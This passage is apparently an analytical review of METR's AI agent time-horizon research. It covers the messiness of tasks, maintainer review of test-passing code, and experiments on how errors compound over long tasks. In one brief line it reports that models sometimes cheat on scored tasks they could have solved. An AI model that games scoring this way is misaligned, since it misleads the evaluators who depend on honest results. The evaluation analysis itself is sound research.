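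METR's tasks are so alike that an effect that mattered would be hard to detect, which makes a null result less informative. According to Fithian, all 228 tasks in the current suite have the same three parts: written instructions, a place to submit the solution and a function that scores it. The suite also covers only a narrow part of all economically valuable work, across which METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude.

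As a rough calculation, suppose there were 150 independent tasks, and that excess success varied between them with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If half the tasks had a feature, a difference of about 14 points would be significant after the correction. If only ten tasks lacked it, the difference would have to be about 28 points, and the test would miss a feature whose absence lowered success by 20 points about four times in five. An effect that size would matter to anyone deciding whether to use an agent, since METR's curve predicts a fall from 50% to 30% when a task becomes 2.7 times as long.

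Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because the tasks aren't independent. The 189 tasks in the full HCAST set belong to only 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models do without writing out their reasoning.

Errors in task length add noise to the test. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the length of the rest. If a task's estimated length equals an agent's 50% horizon but is four times too long, the predicted success rate is 50% when it should be 77%. The agent would then seem to beat the prediction by 27 points, whatever features the task had.

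Length estimates are more reliable for shorter tasks, but these models complete most of those tasks. With a 12-hour horizon, roughly what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, and a typical slope, an agent should succeed on about 90% of one-hour tasks, so easy checking can add at most ten points. If Greenblatt's factor of 20 held within METR's suite, an agent would complete 93% of the easily checked tasks at the 12-hour horizon and 50% of the others. A gap that large would very likely have shown up in the study if it had enough tasks of that length. On one-hour tasks the gap would be only nine points. The result is some evidence against a huge effect on METR's longest tasks, but it can't exclude a moderate one.

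The uniform scoring is less of a problem for one part of Greenblatt's claim. Agents can't always see their score while they work, so the suite contains some of the contrast he thinks matters most, between work an agent can check itself and work only the company can check. I expect the null result to be most informative about this contrast, but cheating may complicate it. METR scores cheating as zero, and the author notes that models may cheat on tasks they could have solved. If agents can cheat more easily when they can read the scoring code, those zeros would hide some of the benefit of being able to check their work.

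### Why did the 2025 ratings find an effect?

The cleanness of the tasks can't by itself explain why the two studies disagree, because METR's 2025 study used much the same kind of tasks and still found that excess success fell by 8.1 percentage points per point of messiness. Both studies also used the two-step method of fitting length first, so that method can't explain the disagreement either.

The properties can predict failure when added together, even if most of them look useless individually. METR's total messiness score had a correlation of about 0.5 with excess success. If sixteen uncorrelated properties contributed equally to that, each would have a correlation of only 0.5/√16 = 0.125. With 150 tasks and the correction for 25 tests, a study would have about a 9% chance of detecting any particular one. The properties do overlap, though. If each pair had a correlation of 0.2, each property's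 correlation with excess success would double to 0.25, and the chance of detecting it would rise to a little over half. The 2026 study did combine features, but mostly by requiring several at once, so a task that narrowly failed one condition counted the same as a task that failed them all.

The AI grader may also have made mistakes. The author spot-checked some grades and found them reasonable, but says that some definitions were vague and that they didn't always know the tasks well enough to judge. The grader, GPT-5.4, also had no reference solutions, which might have shown how much new thinking a task required. If half the tasks have a feature, and the grader mislabels 20% of the tasks that have it and 20% of those that don't, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 12. Human raters make mistakes too, and neither study gives an error rate that would let us compare them with the AI grader.

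Newer models may also cope better with limited queries or missing tests than the early-2025 agents METR had in mind when it chose its properties. Choosing properties with those agents in mind may also have inflated the 2025 effect. The 2026 author also chose features based on current theories, but registered them before the full analysis.

The published results can't separate these explanations, because the models, the features, the raters and the way of combining ratings all changed together. Changing them one at a time would take fairly little work. Comparing the 2025 ratings with the four newer models' success rates would show whether the effect had faded. Comparing GPT-5.4's grades with the older models' success rates would test the grades on agents for which METR found an effect. Adding the grades into one score would show how much the result depends on summing. Human raters could also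 regrade a sample using the 2026 definitions.

Even a precise null result would leave much of messiness untested. The 2026 list has no feature for unclear instructions, changing environments or coordination with others, and METR's tasks involve little of these. An agent that does equally well on METR's tasks with a visible score and tasks without one could still fail when a client can't explain what she wants.

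### Later discussion and harder tasks

METR's *Notes*, its list of smaller research updates, had no repeat or reanalysis of the feature grading by mid-November 2026. Other writers have instead questioned the categories. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" groups together different kinds of task. Some may be hard to verify only because checking is expensive, for example, and one reader of the essay expects AI to automate these much sooner than the others. A yes-or-no feature that combines several kinds will average their effects.

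The grade can also depend on the model. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that a task may look unverifiable partly because of what current models can and can't do. Under the 2026 definitions, a task counts as easy to check if the agent can build its own way of measuring progress, and a better agent can do that on more of the same tasks.

The author's leading explanation for the null result was that the spike may be much more noticeable outside METR's suite. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues provides some support. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks depend on judgement far more than METR's older ones do, but showing that this caused the failures would require comparing these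 tasks with checkable ones that take people equally long.

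## The same task made messier or judged more strictly

The ratings compare tasks that differ in many ways at once. METR has also run a few smaller experiments in which the work stays largely the same. In one, it made a single task messier and ran the same agent on both versions.

### A document search with scrambled file names

The task, from HCAST, gives the agent a set of nested folders containing papers and asks how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". The answer is four. Kwa and colleagues altered this task in several ways and describe the most notable version, in which they replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files uninformative names such as "final" and "my_file". They also removed the report's name from the prompt, which told the agent only to look in one of the resources in a certain folder.

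People took 53 minutes on the scrambled version and 24 minutes on the original. But o1 succeeded more often on the scrambled version, at 50% compared with 34% on the original.

The original prompt mistakenly called the "ARA report" the "AR report". o1 often searched the files for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing and guessed. When the prompt left out that phrase, o1 searched more broadly and found the report more often.

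With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a typical slope of 0.6, length alone predicts a success rate of about 60% on a 24-minute task and 43% on a 53-minute one. The success rate on the scrambled version is close to the prediction, while the rate on the original, tidy version is 26 percentage points below it. The tidy version was unusually hard for its length because of a single misleading phrase, which none of METR's sixteen messiness properties would obviously pick up.

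The experiment can't show how much the scrambled names mattered, because the prompt changed too. Meaningless names presumably make the search harder, while removing the misleading phrase makes it easier, and the experiment measured only the combined effect. Testing the scrambled names with the old prompt, and the old names with the new prompt, would have separated the two effects.

The two versions also had only about a hundred runs between them. If half were on each, the 95% interval for the 16-point improvement is about −3 to 35 points, so o1 may not have improved at all. Picking the most notable of several versions also makes a lucky result more likely. Still, the runs make it unlikely that o1 fell from 34% to about 21%, the drop expected from the extra human time.

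A result from one model on one task is weak evidence about messiness in general, but it does show that something can slow people down without making a task harder for an agent.

### Code changes timed with insiders and outsiders

Kwa and colleagues also tested models on five recent issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from one of METR's own code repositories. METR's staff needed this work done anyway, and nobody had chosen the issues for being easy to score automatically. The team split one issue that contained two unrelated jobs, which made six tasks.

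The repository's maintainers recorded how long each task took them. Outside contractors attempted four of the tasks. The maintainers then reviewed the models' solutions as they would a colleague's work, scoring each one 0 if it needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could accept it, 0.75 if they could accept it despite small flaws, and 1 if it was fine as it stood.

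| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o's mean score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean score | o1's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

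The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and one of their four solutions scored only 0.25. They often didn't know the tools or techniques the repository used. All three models scored zero on the two tasks that no contractor attempted, which took maintainers 20 minutes and almost four hours.

Kwa and colleagues concluded that contractors' times predicted the models' results reasonably well and maintainers' times did not. A rough calculation supports this, using the three models' horizons on METR's main suite (about 9, 29 and 39 minutes) and a slope of 0.6. The contractors' times predict an average success rate of 25% on the four tasks in the table, close to the models' actual average of 30%, while the maintainers' times predict 71%.

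Even contractors' times don't explain why models succeed at some of these tasks and fail at others. Adding comments to ten files took maintainers less than five minutes and contractors 93, yet no model succeeded in about 30 runs. o1 failed every time, though it did well on two tasks that took contractors 69 and 81 minutes, and 12 extra minutes can't account for the difference in results. Kwa and colleagues thought that the models knew the tools better than the contractors did but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. Writing a good comment probably depends on that context, since the writer has to know what won't be obvious to the next reader.

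The comparison also shows that human time already includes some of the mess. A maintainer knows where everything is and why it is there, while a contractor or an agent has to find out. If researchers time the contractor, finding out counts toward the task's length, but if they time the maintainer, the same task is short and the missing context has to count as messiness.

On these four tasks, using contractors' times instead of maintainers' adds 2.5 to 4.2 doublings of length. Average success in METR's main suite falls by about 7 percentage points per doubling, so some 17 to 30 points of failure could be attributed to length instead of messiness, even with the same tasks and agents. Because METR times contractors, its messiness analysis counts some difficulty as length that a manager would call missing context.

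METR tries to keep this small by designing its main tasks to need little background. Its contractors are also probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times.

Being new to a codebase may slow people down more on short tasks than on long ones. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors who were new to the code on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The benchmark includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as expected.

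Six tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but this would make sense if getting to know a project takes a roughly fixed amount of time. An hour of reading turns a five-minute fix into a 65-minute task and a four-hour fix into a five-hour one. Short tasks would then look much more alike in length when outsiders are timed than when the people who normally do them are.

In the experiment on METR's own code, maintainers judged the models' solutions by hand, but the models' horizons come from tasks that a program scores. This difference could affect the experiment's main conclusion. The models may have done worse than the maintainers' times predicted because the scoring was stricter, not because they lacked context.

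### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Scoring the same solutions in both ways removes this problem. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. They had also written tests for their solutions, and the agent couldn't see these tests.

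The agent passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 points. METR then scored one solution from each of 15 tasks holistically, judging whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was acceptable, including the four that had passed the tests.

All four solutions that passed lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar checks. One had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

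In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text only between visible characters, so that it doesn't split an emoji made of several codes. Its code worked as well as the human version but was longer, because the agent ignored a helper function the project already had and added unnecessary checks. It also failed on tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that someone could fix all this in 15 minutes.

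METR estimated that the 15 solutions needed an average of 42 minutes of repairs each, and that the four that passed needed an average of 26 minutes. The 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours that an average task took its original developer. METR's reviewers made these estimates by comparing each solution with the human one, and nobody carried out the repairs. Still, the estimates suggest that an agent with a success rate of zero could have saved people some time.

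Four solutions are too few to show that test-passing code is rarely usable. Even if half of such solutions were usable, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four would be.

Holistic scoring also changes the task by adding requirements. The agent's instructions covered testing its code and running any formatting checks, but not documentation. It could have found the standards by looking around the repository, which is well documented. Failing to notice a standard is a different problem from being unable to meet it, and a sentence in the prompt might fix the first. METR's messiness ratings couldn't capture this effect, because programs score all the tasks in its main suite.

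METR compares the 38% success rate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour, which predicts about 44% on a 1.3-hour task. Judged by automatic tests, then, these tasks were about as hard as their length suggests. They should be harder than HCAST tasks of the same length, because the people who did them knew the projects well, and outside contractors would take longer on the same issues. A footnote says the tasks might be expected to be easier than HCAST tasks for the same reason, which seems backwards.

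If so, the agent did surprisingly well. Insiders' times roughly predicted its success when tests scored the work, but on METR's internal issues, which maintainers scored, they predicted much more success than agents achieved. This suggests that strict judgement, and not only missing context, lowered the scores on the internal issues, but the evidence is weak because the models and repositories also differed.

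### Maintainers review 296 changes

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means accepting it into the official code.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents, covering 95 issues. The changes came from five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

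Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

By METR's counts, about 56% of the agents' attempts passed the tests, while the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 21%, or 34.9 points lower. Adjusting for inconsistent reviewing narrows the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

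The adjustment could be too harsh on the agents or too lenient. The human changes had already been through rounds of review and correction, while each agent submitted once and got no feedback. For this reason, METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. But it also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that all four test-passing solutions had in 2025, and it removed leftover debugging files before the review.

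Style objections explain only part of the gap. Maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes scored above 80%, so that is a fairly low bar for success. Even by that standard, the agents' scores were only about half of their test scores. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real faults. The tests rarely rejected valid changes. Maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid one for only one issue.

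How much agents lose also depends a good deal on which project's standards they have to meet. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

In METR's note on the limitations of time horizons, Thomas Kwa argues that we should expect such gaps because AI companies train models on automatically scored tasks. He says a benchmark of these tasks will overestimate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' own, which he considers hard to achieve.

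The newest model in METR's review dates from September 2025, so the gap may have changed since. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports results from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition that tests whether code is ready to merge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the benchmark's "Diamond" tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These scores suggest that later models still often write code that a project wouldn't accept. But we can't tell how much stricter judgement lowers scores without results from ordinary tests on the same tasks.

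### Does the loss grow with task length?

Stricter judgement clearly lowers agents' success. Whether it also helps explain why success falls as tasks get longer is a separate matter. If projects never accept work that fails its tests, which METR's check on 27 issues suggests is nearly true, then for a task of length *t*

$$P(\text{accepted} \mid t) = P(\text{passes} \mid t)\times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{passes},\, t)$$

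Suppose an agent passes the tests on 80% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, and reviewers accept half of the passing work at both lengths. Review then lowers its success rate by more percentage points on short tasks (from 80% to 40%) than on long ones (from 40% to 20%), but the agent is still twice as likely to succeed on a short task. In this case, test scores overstate how good agents are but correctly show how much their success rate falls, in relative terms, as tasks get longer. Whatever explains the decline in test scores also explains the decline in accepted work.

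If reviewers instead accepted 60% of the passing work on short tasks and only 20% on long ones, the acceptance rates would be 48% and 8%, making the agent six times as likely to succeed on a short task as on a long one. Some of the decline would then come from requirements that tests don't check. A time horizon based on tests would be most misleading for the long jobs that people hope to delegate.

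METR's 2026 review appears at first to support a growing loss under stricter judging. METR fitted success against the benchmark's time estimates, using either the tests or the maintainers' decisions to define success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. METR describes the test-based figure as roughly a sevenfold overstatement. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 31 and 6 minutes.

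But a horizon can shrink this much even if reviewers reject the same share of passing work at every task length. An agent with a 50-minute horizon by the tests and a slope of 0.6 passes the tests on about 83% of eight-minute tasks. If reviewers reject 40% of its passing work, its acceptance rate on those tasks is 83% × 60%, or about 50%, so its horizon falls from 50 minutes to 8. Success rates change slowly with task length, so a modest drop in the whole curve moves the 50% point a long way.

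The fitted horizons are also imprecise. The benchmark's time estimates come in four broad ranges, and only three of its 500 tasks are estimated to take more than four hours. METR warns that estimating the horizons requires extrapolating beyond the data, and treats only the difference in level as robust.

METR's two reviews together cover a wider range of task sizes. In the 2026 review, the human versions of the changes averaged about 17 lines, and roughly half of the agents' test-passing work was acceptable after adjustment. In the 2025 review, the human versions averaged over 500 lines, and none of the four test-passing solutions was acceptable. This pattern would be expected if the loss grew with task size. However, the difference could also be due to the 2025 reviewers' additional requirement for tests and documentation, the projects' different standards, or the very small sample of four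 solutions.

The loss could plausibly grow with task length, since a longer piece of code has more places where a reviewer might object. But some faults don't multiply with length. Missing documentation, for example, may count as one fault whether the job took an hour or a day.

How much work an agent saves also depends on whether repair time grows with the length of the task. If repairs always take about 26 minutes, an agent that passes the tests on an eight-hour job saves most of a workday. If repairs take a third of the original time, as they did on average in 2025, the same job needs more than two and a half hours of repairs. METR's published averages are consistent with both possibilities.

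METR may already have data that would help. Its maintainers estimated how long each change would take them to write from scratch, so sorting the test-passing changes by that estimate would show whether the acceptance rate falls as the time rises. Using the maintainers' estimates avoids counting a contractor's unfamiliarity with the project as part of a task's length. The result would mostly cover small changes, though, and acceptance rates for day-long jobs could be quite different.

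## The same task made longer

The experiments so far made a task messier or judged the result more strictly. Testing length alone requires adding more of the same work, with each step as easy and as clearly specified as the one before. The extra steps often lower the success rate a great deal. It falls faster if the model becomes less accurate as steps accumulate or can't repair its mistakes.

### How small errors add up

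Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *t* steps is then

$$P(t) = p^t$$

and this chance falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
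| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it would let the agent complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

The calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake and that its within-task hazard, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, stays constant. Ord's half-life account of METR's data also assumes a constant hazard. Agents will do worse on long tasks than their results on short ones suggest if the hazard rises during a task, and better if it falls.

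### A running total with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long task when they already know what to do. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they gave it one word, and the model had to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the result. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), it can fail only in execution.

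They tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma 3, and told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, that chance would have been 86%.

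A wrong total carries over into later turns, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model had changed its previous total by the right amount. This accuracy fell over successive turns. Harder arithmetic could explain some of the decline, since the total grows in size from about 50 after one turn to about 460 after a hundred. But two other causes seemed more likely to matter: the growing context (the text the model has to process) and the model's own earlier errors in it.

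To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's previous answers. They measured accuracy at turn 100 after a history of correct answers, and after histories of the same length in which they had made a chosen share of the answers wrong. Even with a correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is consistent with other findings that long contexts make models less accurate. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history. They call this further drop self-conditioning, and suspect it occurs because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

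Larger models were better at handling a long context but not at handling earlier errors in it. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained only correct answers. They still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

But self-conditioning can't explain why these models fail to complete the task. Sinha and colleagues count a run as successful only if it contains no mistakes, so a run has already failed once the model has an error in its context. The success rate therefore depends only on accuracy after a correct history. For the smaller models this accuracy fell over 100 turns, so their hazard rose, while the hazard for the three large models stayed close to constant. Self-conditioning matters on tasks where mistakes can be repaired, because the agent has to repair them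 just when it has become less reliable.

### What reasoning changed

Qwen3 models can also "think", or write out reasoning before they answer. With thinking turned on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. They also suggest that training these models by rewarding correct results makes them less likely to continue whatever came before.

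Removing old turns from the context helped Gemma 3 12B, a non-thinking model. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from its earlier answers. Telling models to recheck their totals helped much less. The Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes while rechecking.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. If accuracy per step is constant, it must be about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini. We can't check that assumption with these results, because each gives only one point on a model's curve of accuracy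 against length.

How hard a task is for a given model also depends on how the steps are divided between turns, not just on how many there are. With the total number of additions fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse when it received them over many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either very small or very large turns.

### Accuracy that falls faster than the formula predicts

If the hazard rises with length, the success rate should fall faster than *p*ᵗ. To test this, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tasks that repeat one operation *N* times, without access to code or other tools. The models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add two *N*-digit numbers, or multiply "Pauli strings", which are rows of symbols from quantum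 mechanics. To multiply them, the model combines the symbols pair by pair using a fixed table and keeps track of an overall factor.

Hou and colleagues measured how often the whole answer was correct and fitted

$$S(N) = \exp\left(-\beta_0\,N\,\alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

where β₀ is the error rate for a single step and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each step added to the task. A constant error rate corresponds to α = 1. It fitted badly on all 19 of their curves, and the estimates of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. The length at which accuracy reached one half ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

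Even values of α this close to 1 make a difference. If a model is right half the time at some length, a constant error rate would make it right 71% of the time at half that length and 25% at double. In the fitted curves, it is right 73% to 89% of the time at half the length and 18% to almost 0% at double.

Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this, since they would make success fall more slowly than a constant error rate predicts. But the result doesn't show that errors become more frequent during a task, because Hou and colleagues scored whole answers. A model might be equally accurate on the first and last letters of a string, but less accurate on both when the string is long. The researchers also put ten problems in each prompt, so adding one step to each problem made the whole reply ten steps longer.

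*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead models the error rate as rising with each step of reasoning, in a straight line:

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L}$$

Here *d* is the number of steps so far, ε₀ the starting error rate, γ how strongly that rate rises, and *L* the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of what it wrote earlier. Adding up these rates over a whole task gives a term that grows with the square of the task's length. Hou and colleagues tried a curve of that form, and it fitted their data about as well as their own curve did. But the acceleration was modest over the 60 steps measured in *The Deterministic Horizon*.

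Splitting a long task into parts can help, as long as the results can be combined reliably. When a Pauli string was split in two and each half multiplied in a separate prompt, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro was right half the time rose from about 80 to 136. Splitting it in three raised that length to 155. If the error rate were constant, splitting would have brought no benefit, because the model would still have had to get the same number of steps right. Gemini 2.5 Flash often lost this benefit when it put the pieces back together. Even when all its pieces were correct, it combined two of them correctly only 82% of the time, and three only 76%.

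### Three error rates in one task

Finding out when errors occur requires scoring every step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, did this on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, Qwen3-8B had to write how many records it had processed, copy a short code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared earlier, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead of copying and adding. The model's thinking mode was off, and its own answers stayed in its context. Serval ran the ledger 20 times and repeated all 20 runs on a second machine. These are the error rates from the first machine.

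| Part of the step | Errors per step, first 200 records | Errors per step, last 200 records |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing duplicates | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| Copying the code and adding the numbers | 0.37–0.49% | 0.37–0.49% |
| Counting the records | 0 | 0 |

So within one task, the hazard rose for one part of the work, stayed roughly constant for another and was zero for a third. The constant part is enough to make long runs fail: at 0.4% per step, the chance of 400 steps without an error is only 20%. (The data don't rule out that this rate also rose, perhaps to about double.)

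Late in a run, the model made two kinds of error in recognizing duplicates. It missed many repeats separated by 150 or 300 records, which couldn't occur earlier. It also marked new codes as duplicates, once in 3,860 new records in the first half of the run and 39 times in 3,740 in the second. For repeats separated by only 5 or 40 records, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it hadn't become worse at spotting recent repeats. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra errors came from the position in the run, the longer context or the larger number of codes to remember. Length and difficulty are also hard to separate here because a longer ledger has room for repeats that are further apart, which the model missed more often.

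Self-conditioning probably doesn't explain the rise, because the rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind. But that count included just five late errors on each machine.

The counter never failed in 8,000 steps, whereas larger models from the same family soon lost the running total in Sinha and colleagues' task. Adding one to the previous line is much easier than looking up a number and adding it. But the counter failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, while copying and adding were about as accurate as before.

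Serval also made the count in the model's history ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because the model still added one correctly each time. A single early mistake can make the final answer wrong even if the model makes no others.

When Serval put the true count before every record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. A single reminder was less reliable. In a test that combined the irrelevant text with one reminder after the first counting error, the model recovered the correct count and kept it for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but lost it again later in 4 of those. The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and a working agent would need an equally reliable source.

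Larger models were better at recognizing duplicates. Late in the run, the error rate of Qwen3-32B was about one twenty-eighth that of Qwen3-8B.

### Longer chains of tool calls

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) includes a task closer to what agents do than adding numbers in a conversation. The agent follows a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at each link to learn where the next one leads. DeepSeek-V3 reached the end of every two- and four-link chain, but only 67% of eight-link chains and 27% of sixteen-link chains. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87% at eight links to 13% at sixteen. If the hazard were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving about 45% for DeepSeek-V3 and 75% for Qwen2.5-72B at sixteen links. The hazard therefore seems to have risen, but each percentage probably comes from only 15 attempts, since all the published percentages are multiples of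 one fifteenth.

Across Mittal's four tasks, a constant hazard fit best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and takes this as evidence that the hazard rises. But agents rarely recovered from an error, so some later steps may have been wrong only because they built on an earlier mistake. The paper's projections to longer tasks are also unreliable. From 61% accuracy per step, the paper predicts 42% success over eight steps, when the formula gives 2%.

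Mittal found that shortening the context made success fall faster as tasks got longer, the opposite of what Sinha and colleagues found for Gemma 3. The results may differ because shortening the context removed only old totals in the running-total task, whereas Mittal thinks it removed earlier reasoning that the agents still needed. Extra context can also hurt performance by itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a longer history, mostly because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

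Some agents can carry out long chains of steps accurately. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5 hashes through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to copy four large numbers from call to call without changing a digit. It produced the right hash in 21 of the 34 runs that gave an answer, or 62%. If it had been 99% accurate on each call, only 14% of runs would have produced the right hash.

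That comparison leaves out 71 runs that used the same provider but gave no answer, some of which Pai and Xian aborted during development. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20%. Nearly half of them stopped within the first 24 calls, so the hazard appears to have fallen after the start. But the runs came from several versions of the service, and if some versions were much worse than others, runs on the worse versions would have ended early, which could also explain the fall.

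The errors weren't independent either. In seven of the longer runs, the model skipped some of the 64 rounds of the calculation, typically jumping from round 39 to round 48. The model also usually failed when its earlier reasoning wasn't kept in its context. But thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment did well without their earlier reasoning, so there may be no general rule about how much of its history an agent should keep.

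### How much of this carries over to real work?

These experiments show that extra length can lower success even when every step is easy and clear. They can't show how much of the decline on METR's tasks comes from length, because most of the experiments give the model little chance to fix a mistake. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Testing the finished result also helps, because the agent can try again if it fails. Three independent attempts with a 37% chance each give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds.

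Agents don't always take such opportunities. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the mistake before the run ended, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the wrong information. However, the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any run that an agent rescued. The annotations also came from an AI model.

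Errors do carry forward in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures they examined in three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, though they had to judge this from descriptions of the runs. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis over many turns, 52% of the errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 involved forgetting, mishandling or inheriting earlier results. Across models, the most common such error was sound work based on an earlier wrong result. We can't tell from either finding how often those agents would have succeeded on shorter versions of the same tasks.

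Real tasks also have steps of very different difficulty, so the effect of length depends on what the added steps are. If an agent has 99.95% accuracy on each of 99 easy steps and 50% on one hard step, it completes the task 48% of the time. Adding another 100 easy steps lowers this only to 45%. If all the steps had been equally hard, with the same 48% success overall, doubling their number would have lowered it to 23%. Success also falls to about 23% if one of the 100 added steps is as hard as the original hard one.

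Success falls more slowly with length on METR's tasks than in most of these experiments. With a typical slope, an agent's success rate drops from 50% to about 35% when the time a task takes a human doubles. A constant hazard would lower it to 25%, and in Hou and colleagues' curves it drops to 18% or less. Recovery could explain the difference, but so could a mixture of easier and harder tasks.

An agent doing real work can also shorten some tasks if it has access to code. It could add 2,000 numbers with a short program, replacing thousands of steps with a few. The repetitive tasks that let an experimenter keep every step equally easy are often the easiest to automate this way. Sinha and colleagues reply that reasoning is often too fuzzy to turn into a program, and that even calling the right tools takes reliable execution.

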